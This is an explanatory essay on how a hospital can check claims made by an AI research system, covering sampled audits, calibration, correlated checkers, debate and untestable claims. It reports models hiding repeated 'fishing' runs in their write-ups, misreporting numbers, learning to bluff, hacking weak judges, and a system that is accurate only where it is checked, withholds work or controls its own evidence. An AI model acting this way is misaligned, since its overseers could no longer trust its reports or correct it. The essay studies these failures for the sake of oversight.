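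If auditors choose the sample after the system has submitted all its claims, the system cannot treat the audited claims differently from the others. It could still work more carefully on the whole list because it expects an audit. That helps with this list, but the result is weak evidence about claims the system makes when it expects no audit.

The limit applies to the whole list, not to every part of it. Suppose the hospital plans to act only on the 100 most surprising claims. All 100 could be among the 500 false ones, and surprising claims are more likely than average to be false. The hospital should therefore draw its sample from the claims it intends to use.

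### Accuracy depends on the kind of claim

Mitchener and colleagues report that scientists who checked KOSMOS's statements for its developers could reproduce 85.5% of those based on data analysis and supported 82.1% of those based on published papers, but only 57.9% of the interpretations. The overall rate was 79.4%. The statements came from three reports that the developers considered representative, and the scientists did not see the code or papers behind the statements.

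The rates correspond to 47 of 55 statements for data analysis, 23 of 28 for published papers and 11 of 19 for interpretations. The interval for interpretations therefore runs from about 36% to 77%, and it should be wider because all the statements came from three reports. The independent audit by Nusrat and Nusrat covered too few hypotheses to give a rate.

The overall figure of 79.4% depends on the mix of statements. A random sample of 60 from these reports would include only about 11 interpretations, such as "this protein causes heart failure", which is the kind of claim a drug company would pay for. The hospital could draw a separate sample for each kind of statement, but with 20 tests per kind and no failures, the upper limit on the error rate for each would be 14%. The hospital would also need a new sample for a new disease, a new type of measurement or a new version of the AI model,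 because the old sample wouldn't show how often the system is wrong there.

Write-ups can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a method for training language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

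Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its repeats in its own. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully. An audit that tested each sentence for truth might have passed much of both write-ups, so the hospital should test the claim a reader would take away.

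In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of computing on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a rejection rate, but they fit the KOSMOS figures, in which analysis was more reliable than interpretation.

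Newer models may behave better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on the benchmark that peralice used, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But in some of those runs, the numbers it reported using differed slightly from the ones in its code. Less cheating doesn't guarantee accurate reports, so the hospital needs to measure both cheating and reporting accuracy.

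### Choosing what else to test

After the random audit, the hospital has 20 tests left. A test is useful only if its result could change what the hospital does. If the hospital would otherwise act on a claim, a test can save it from the loss it would suffer if the claim were false. If it would otherwise ignore the claim, a test can recover the gain it would miss if the claim were true. For a test that always gives the right answer:

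value of the test = the smaller of (chance true × gain if true) and (chance false × loss if false)

Here are four claims that the system might make, with invented figures in thousands of pounds that include a value for patients' health:

| Claim | Chance true | Gain from acting if true | Loss from acting if false | Value of a test | Cost of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a low score can skip a follow-up scan | 90% | 400 | 3,000 | 300 | 60 |
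| A common heart drug works poorly in people with one genetic variant | 30% | 500 | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| A cheap blood marker shows who needs an extra ultrasound | 60% | 200 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Blocking a certain protein prevents heart failure | 1% | 20,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

The hospital should first test the claim about skipping scans, because a mistake would be very harmful, even though this claim is the most likely to be true. The claim about the drug is also worth testing. The hospital could use the blood marker without a separate test and watch the results, because an unnecessary ultrasound does little damage. The protein could be very valuable, but a 1% chance that the claim is true doesn't justify an expensive trial. If a cheap laboratory experiment raised that chance to 20%, the trial would be justified.

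The chances are the weakest part of such a table. The random audit helps because it gives a success rate for the system's own claims. These 20 targeted tests should stay out of the audit's total because the hospital chose them for being unusual.

The effort needed to check a claim depends partly on what the developers release. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, most of them for computing research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had available the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. Only 38% had any reported method of checking that their findings were new.

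Testing something that many claims share can also take less work than testing each claim separately. If 3,000 of the claims rely on blood samples from one laboratory, a single check for batch effects there could undermine all of them.

### Keeping a record of stated confidence

The hospital could save a lot of effort if the AI system could identify its less reliable claims. The hospital should therefore ask for a probability with every claim, fixed before testing, and compare these probabilities with the results. Jack Clark's newsletter quotes researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who argue that a confident wrong number is worse than honest uncertainty, because the people who use it can't tell that it is wrong.

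Suppose the 60 audited claims include 30 that the system rated 95% likely, of which 24 turn out to be true, and 30 that it rated 60% likely, of which 18 turn out to be true. The system was overconfident about the first group, where only 80% were true (interval 63% to 90%). The ratings are still useful, because the higher-rated claims were true more often. Until the hospital has more results, it can read "95%" as about 80%.

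A common summary is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. If only 20% of a system's claims are true and it rates every claim 90% likely, its score is 0.65. Rating every claim 20% likely would improve the score to 0.16, but the ratings still wouldn't help the hospital choose between claims. The hospital therefore needs to check both the Brier score and whether claims with higher ratings are true more often.

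An AI model's confidence in an experimental prediction often doesn't indicate whether the prediction is right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) turned recent studies in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 questions about the results of experiments. Fifteen AI models, without web access, answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The models' accuracy was about 20% regardless of their stated confidence, and it was no higher for outcomes they rated as predictable without an experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they thought were unpredictable to about 80% on those they thought were very predictable.

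The models also did better on the questions that the experts rated as predictable. So a cardiologist who can't tell whether a claim is true may still be able to tell whether anyone could know without an experiment. The hospital could use those ratings to decide which claims most need a test. The study's models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have overtaken, so the hospital should keep a record for the system it uses.

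### Whether AI can do the checking

If AI makes claims easier to generate, it might also make them easier to check. Most evidence on this concerns reproduction, which means getting the same result from the original data. A reproduced result can still be an artifact of that data. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) list ten earlier benchmarks for AI agents, and only one, ReplicatorBench, involves new data.

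*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 39 claims from social and behavioural science that human teams had already tried to replicate. Of these claims, 20 had met the team's criteria and 19 had not. An agent must first register a plan, then follow it and decide whether the claim holds up (Center for Open Science, *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, 2026).

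Agents running GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict in 76.9% of cases (30 of 39, with an interval from about 62% to 87%) when they were given the new data and analysis code. Three other models agreed in 49% to 67% of cases. Always answering "replicated" would have scored 51%. Running the analysis well wasn't enough to reach the right verdict, since GPT-5 and another model, o3, both scored about 95 out of 100 for carrying out the analysis, but o3 agreed with the humans only 67% of the time. GPT-5's agreement also fell when it had to write the code itself.

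The agents were much worse at finding new data. Suitable data were available online for 19 of the studies, but no model found everything it needed for more than three of them. GPT-5 is over a year old, and newer models may well do better.

A checker that is right 77% of the time, for both true and false claims, is most useful when many of the claims are true. If half of the 10,000 claims are true, 77% of those it accepts will be true. If only 5% are true, it will accept about 2,570 claims, of which 385, or 15%, are true. Because that is three times the original rate, the checker's results can help the hospital decide what to test next, but they aren't a reason to accept those claims.

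Asking a model whether a claim sounds right, without running anything, takes even less effort. The results from Sehwag and colleagues are discouraging, and so are those from a larger study of forecasts. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 scientific advances. When six models had to choose which of several approaches would lead to an advance, the best was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they had to predict whether an advance would happen by a given date, none scored above 53%, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The models were also overconfident.

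The second result is weaker evidence about checking than it looks. A model asked whether researchers will show a very specific effect by December can reasonably answer "no" even if it rates the effect as real, because few specific effects appear on schedule. The contrast still matters to an overseer because a model that is good at picking a plausible mechanism can make a claim sound convincing without being able to tell whether the claim is true.

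### Checkers that share the discoverer's mistakes

Two AI models may have learned from the same papers and the same kind of human feedback. If a popular but mistaken paper led one to a false claim, the other may accept the claim for the same reason. For example, all 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated trends with the same basic method.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 claims are false and a checker catches 90% of false claims. It misses 50, and a second checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's leaves 5. Now suppose 200 of the 500 come from a blind spot that the checkers share with the discoverer, and each checker catches only 10% of those but still catches 90% of the other 300. The first checker leaves 30 ordinary false claims and 180 from the blind spot. The second reduces these to 3 and 162. More checkers of the same kind would make the list look well examined while leaving most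 of the remaining false claims in it.

The hospital can use a model from another company as the checker, though the two models' training data probably overlap. It is safer to give the checker different evidence, such as data from a new cohort, so that its verdict depends less on what it learned in training. The hospital can also plant known false claims in the list and count how many the checker catches, but this tests only for kinds of mistake that someone has thought of.

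The hospital can draw its random audit from the claims that its checker accepted. If it audits 60 of them and all 60 pass a decisive test on patients, probably no more than about 5% of the accepted claims are false. This holds even if nobody knows how the checker works or what it shares with the discoverer.

### When false claims feed later discoveries

Errors can compound if an AI system uses accepted claims as the starting point for new ones. If each accepted claim has a 95% chance of being true and their errors are unrelated, a conclusion that needs ten of them to be true has only about a 60% chance of being true.

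Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a system that repeats four steps. It generates claims, checks them, stores the ones it accepts, and retrains on the store. As it succeeds, it uses up the truths that are easy to find, so fewer of its proposals are both true and new. The false proposals keep coming. The share of newly accepted claims that are false is approximately:

false share = (d × U) / (r × M + d × U)

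Here M is the share of proposals that are true and new, U is the share that are false, r is the chance that the checker accepts a new truth, and d is the chance that it accepts a falsehood. The remaining proposals repeat truths the system already has. This is the post-study calculation again, with a prior that falls as the system makes progress.

Suppose half of all proposals are false, and the checker accepts 80% of new truths and 1% of falsehoods:

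| Proposals that are true and new | Newly accepted claims that are false | Highest d that would keep this at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 24% | 0.17% |
| 0.2% | 76% | 0.017% |

The checker is equally good in every row, so an overseer who audited the first batch and found 97% of its claims true could be badly wrong about a later batch. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap.

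The formula assumes that the system draws its proposals independently, that the checker judges each one independently, and that any particular new truth is unlikely to turn up in a given batch. If the checker has a blind spot, its verdicts are not independent. The average number of false acceptances could stay the same, but they would tend to cluster, so a few batches without any would be less reassuring.

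The formula also counts a false claim each time the checker accepts it, but a true claim only once. If the system keeps proposing the same few false claims, the store will contain fewer distinct errors than the table suggests. There is also no trap if false proposals become rarer as fast as new truths do, or if the checker improves fast enough.

Retraining can make an accepted error harder to escape. In a simplified model by Avestimehr and colleagues, each round of retraining multiplies the probability of proposing a claim by a factor that is larger for claims already in the store. Suppose a false claim in the store and an undiscovered true claim are equally likely to be proposed at first, and the false claim gains a relative advantage of 10% per round. After 50 rounds, the system is about 117 times as likely to propose the false claim, and it may never find the true one.

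Pulling each update back towards a fixed starting distribution limits this effect. Undiscovered truths can still be proposed if the starting distribution included them, but the false claims remain. The model describes only the probabilities of proposals, not how a neural network learns, so the figure of 117 is an illustration rather than a forecast.

The hospital can limit the damage by recording which earlier claims each new claim relies on. When a claim fails a test, staff can find and withdraw every claim that depended on it. They should also periodically retest a random sample of the stored claims, using patients whose data played no part in accepting those claims, and retrain the system without the ones that fail.

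## Handling claims that no available outcome can test

The heart-failure score takes ten years to test, but eventually each person either develops heart failure or doesn't. Other claims have no available outcome to test them against. If an AI system reports that a particular patient would have died without surgery, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Doctors can't find out within their careers whether a gene therapy given to newborns is safe for life. No hospital will give pregnant women a drug just to see whether it harms their babies. And no instrument measures the pain of a patient who can't speak or move.

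Some of these claims are partly testable. A hospital can't tell from one outcome whether a forecast probability was accurate, but it can check a hundred similar forecasts together. Animal studies and accidental exposures give some evidence about a drug's effects in pregnancy. The difficult cases are those where the overseer has to decide before such evidence exists, or where it will never exist.

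### What Alice says and what Alice thinks

Paul Christiano calls facts of this kind inaccessible information. Roughly, a fact is accessible if people can check it, or if a model that learned only from checkable facts would report it correctly. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. Its developers can check each prediction by waiting for her to speak. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking. But the developers can't check a report of her thoughts, so they can't reward a true report over a false one that sounds right.

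Training might therefore produce a model that predicts which answer will please the person asking and gives that answer, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. The pleasing answer to a question about Alice's words is the true one, because the developers will check it, but for a question about her thoughts it is whatever they find believable. This model and an honest one could have identical records on everything anyone can check.

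Alex Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts future positions accurately. They also want to know why the planets move this way, so they train the network to add a description in words. They don't know the law of gravity, so they can reward descriptions only for being short and plausible, and many plausible descriptions are false.

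Flint concludes that people need to look inside such a model, or design systems they understand instead of searching for one that scores well. Christiano replied that search currently produces much better AI than design, though AI designers might one day close the gap. A reader also objected that ancient astronomers predicted positions in the sky without any law of gravity, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that the network contains the law, and there may be no true explanation inside it to extract.

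Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of Christiano's worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They show that no training method that gives feedback only on a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers see the same reports and have no record of sunshine. When asked whether the sun was shining, the system could give its own best estimate or the answer that the developers would believe. A system that does either can get full marks in training. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the inside of the system.

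### Safety research as a hard case

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 its Claude models led 26% of the company's research and development work. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised.

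*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automating alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety case, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper considers one that ends with an estimated probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

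Researchers can't test whether a powerful model is safe by giving it a real chance to cause a disaster, so they have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models, and probes of a network's internal numbers. Someone must then judge what the results show about a model with real power, and that judgement can be wrong. Physicists once wrongly accepted the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, but they were able to correct the mistake through later experiments and theory. A company that wrongly judges a dangerous model to be safe may not get that chance.

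Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to spot. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones reviewers miss. Some errors may be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers will also have far more to read, and some arguments may use concepts they can't follow.

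Even if every paper is sound, people can combine their results wrongly. Suppose an overseer initially thinks the next model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each of which had an 80% chance of appearing if the model is safe and a 40% chance if it isn't. If the papers are independent, each one doubles the odds that the model is safe. The final odds are 1,024 to 1, so the probability that the model is unsafe is about 0.1%.

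Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, an unsafe model produces reassuring results as often as a safe one. This possibility raises the probability that the model is unsafe more than 90-fold, to about 9%. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%, just as further cohorts with the same flaw could not rule out an artifact.

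Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect this kind of failure but don't measure how often it would happen. Their argument is strongest where a safety case depends on many weak pieces of evidence. A single decisive experiment would avoid most of the problem, but nobody has found one.

### Using testable research to oversee the rest

Carlsmith is more hopeful. Much alignment research is experimental science, in which researchers change how they train a model and measure the effect. Other work, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research, cannot be tested this way when people must judge it, so they can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using a great deal of it to improve oversight. People could then use that oversight to supervise AI systems that do conceptual research.

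Automating the experiments seems feasible because scientists have a fairly good record of judging experimental work. But that record depends partly on having had time to find mistakes. Geneticists took years to discover that most candidate genes were false leads, and an automated programme might build on a mistake within days.

Using experiments to improve oversight is the most convincing part of the plan, because researchers can test an oversight method on questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data and seeing whether physicists from other specialities can use the system to reproduce them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and count how many the judges catch. They would then have an error rate for each method.

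The weak point is the move from these questions to ones that nobody can answer. If people can judge physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a system on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to estimate how it will do on level 3. Nobody can measure the error in that estimate, which is why Bowkis and colleagues object to training on easier tasks. In Carlsmith's favour, the plan aims only for research as good as that of top human experts, a much smaller jump than superintelligence. Carlsmith accepts that the plan's evidence about behaviour would be unreliable if a system were deliberately manipulating it.

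### Carrying trust over from testable claims

An overseer can trust a system's untestable claims because its testable ones were right. Suppose an AI system estimates patients' pain from videos of their faces. A hospital could check it on people who can describe their pain, then on people who lost their speech after a stroke and later recovered it. If the system did well in both groups, doctors might use it for people who will never speak again. This assumes that what made the system accurate in the first two groups also works in the third, and that the system reports what it has learned in the same way for all three.

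Recent evidence for this assumption is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that language models trained on easier problems did not consistently do well on harder ones, or vice versa. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 178 real requests from users of a scientific AI agent that their company sells. AI judges rated every model's communication above its scientific accuracy, and the most common fault was overclaiming, so clear writing is a poor reason to trust a model's claims.

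In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show how training can separate what a model knows from what it reports. They asked models whether computer programs were correct. A test can confirm a bug, but no number of tests can prove that a program has none. Suppose a valid example of a bug earns 1 point and 70% of the model's examples are valid, so reporting a bug earns 0.7 points on average. Bluffing then earns a higher average score than looking for the bug if answering "correct" always earns 0.8 points, but not if it always earns 0.5.

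This comparison predicted most of the results for code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Honesty never collapsed in runs where an honest attempt earned more reward on average at the start. It usually collapsed where bluffing earned clearly more, although some models near the boundary improved fast enough to stay honest. After a collapse on the simpler logic puzzles, a probe fitted before training could still detect the truth from the model's internals. Raising the reward for finding bugs even further caused the opposite problem, and two models began to call about half of the correct programs buggy.

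These were small models, but any system may have learned the truth about an untestable question and still report something else, depending on what its training rewarded. So the hospital should ask how the developers rewarded answers they couldn't check.

Better training might help. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a small model to judge simple sums while rewarding it for agreeing with users, even when they were wrong. Each training example included a label for how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When told that its evaluator was strict, a setting it had never seen in training, the model approved 22% of the wrong sums, compared with 48% for a model trained without labels. But three of the nine runs failed to improve. In a second experiment, on political balance, the method beat ordinary training on biased articles, but the original model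 did even better without extra training.

### Testing what follows from the claim

A claim that nobody can test directly may still have testable consequences. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and rough position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. As Friedl and colleagues recount, Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846, about one degree from the calculated position. Urbain Le Verrier, one of those who had predicted Neptune, later used the same kind of reasoning to propose a planet inside Mercury's orbit from irregularities in Mercury's motion. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity explained the irregularities instead.

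The method assumes that the consequence would be unlikely if the claim were false. If the AI system's score measures pain, a painkiller should lower it. A muscle relaxant, which some patients need anyway, relaxes the face without relieving pain, so it should not lower the score. If it does, the score probably reflects facial movement. The best recent evidence for this approach in AI research comes from the regime-shift check, which exposed several wrong explanations in simulated physics, though only on cases its designer had already classified.

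Claims about an AI system's hidden goals are harder to test by their consequences. A trustworthy model and one that would misbehave only if it had real power may behave identically in every safe test. If they do, a passed test doesn't help researchers tell which model they have, however often they repeat it.

### Debate between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. The method assumes that true answers are easier to defend against attack than false ones, and that the judge can recognise a good attack.

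In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had non-experts choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who then read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard from one AI adviser arguing for a single answer.

This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group, which gives an interval of roughly 47% to 67% for their final accuracy, and guessing would be right half the time. The experiment was also designed so that about half the judges would start with a mistaken belief, so a debate that merely confused everyone could have raised accuracy from 41% towards 50%. The difference in final accuracy between the debate and the adviser is only about 1.2 standard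 errors. A weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Skilled rhetoric can also influence the verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. Of the manipulated debates, Liu and colleagues kept only those that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. A debater may not need tricks to mislead a judge. *When Honesty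 is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a judge can confirm a true statement and still draw the wrong conclusion because of how the debater framed it.

Debate may be more useful in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its real accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic attacking its solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up. When training used the correct answers, the peak was 77.3%. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time.

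Kenton and colleagues could measure this because mathematics problems have known answers. A safety case is harder to debate because its parts are uncertain and related to one another. Bowkis and colleagues note that existing methods do not combine judgements about such parts well. For now, an overseer should use debate to find weak points that people can check, and treat the winner's answer as modest evidence at most.

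### Declining to act

An overseer can also refuse to rely on a claim, which makes sense if acting on a false claim would do much more harm than ignoring a true one. If the loss from acting on a false claim would be 99 times the gain from acting on a true one, acting is worthwhile only if the claim is more than 99% likely to be true. The ten papers that share a theory, even with any number of similar papers added, cannot raise the probability of safety above about 91%, so a company facing those stakes should not release the model.

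People who refuse to rely on a claim can sometimes still act. For example, doctors who distrust the pain score can give pain relief to any patient with an injury that usually hurts.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a formal rule for AI companies. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. The rule assumes that people who understand the work will notice what is wrong with it, and that the company will accept the delay. The audits are still only a proposal, and a team could pass one and still be wrong about what its results imply. The alternatives also have little practical record. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses debate or similar oversight methods in production.

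*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to make AI agents act cautiously, with formal guarantees. It draws on conformal methods, which typically use past cases to set a cut-off that limits the error rate. Such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble the old ones, which is hard to establish for an action nobody has tried.

An overseer who ignored every untestable claim could also make mistakes, and might lose out to less careful competitors. Christiano imagines a similar case, in which a company makes every decision by testing its effect on things that are easy to measure. The company would let its software decay and lose its customers' goodwill, because the tests would measure neither.

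### When the source knows about the test

The statistical methods used so far all assume that the source of a claim doesn't choose its claims, or how hard it works on them, with the test in mind. This assumption holds for blood proteins, which don't change because a hospital has planned a trial, but it may not hold for a capable AI system.

Suppose a system submits 10,000 claims, of which 2,000 are untestable. The hospital tests 300 random claims from the other 8,000, and all of them pass. Probably no more than about 1% of the 8,000 are false, and the random audit supports that limit regardless of how or why the system produced the claims. But all 2,000 untestable claims could still be false, because a system that is accurate only on testable claims would produce the same audit result as one that is accurate on all claims.

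This can happen without any plan to deceive, because developers who keep the versions that pass their tests may select one that has learned which questions people check. A deliberate strategy would be harder to detect. Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee's code, which may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee is trying to hide. A system could also withhold its best work, and testing the claims it submits can't reveal a discovery it never reported.

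The AI system should have no control over how data is collected or stored. If it decides which patients get heart scans, summarises the notes that staff use to count cases, or can edit the database, the hospital is partly checking the system against data that the system itself influenced. One of Christiano's examples contrasts what a computer screen shows with whether someone has compromised the computer. If the system controls the evidence, people can no longer check facts that they once could.

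The hospital should therefore have the diagnoses recorded by staff who don't see the system's predictions, and the blood measured by a separate laboratory. It should keep sealed copies of the data on a computer that the system can't access. It should also draw the sample for its random audit by a method that the system can't predict, such as rolling dice.

These precautions don't stop a system from guessing which claims people can test. The hospital can make that harder by including testable questions that look untestable. It could ask the system for the pain scores of stroke patients who can't speak, without revealing which of them doctors expect to recover their speech. It could then compare the scores with what those patients later report. This works only if the system can't predict from the videos which patients will recover their speech.
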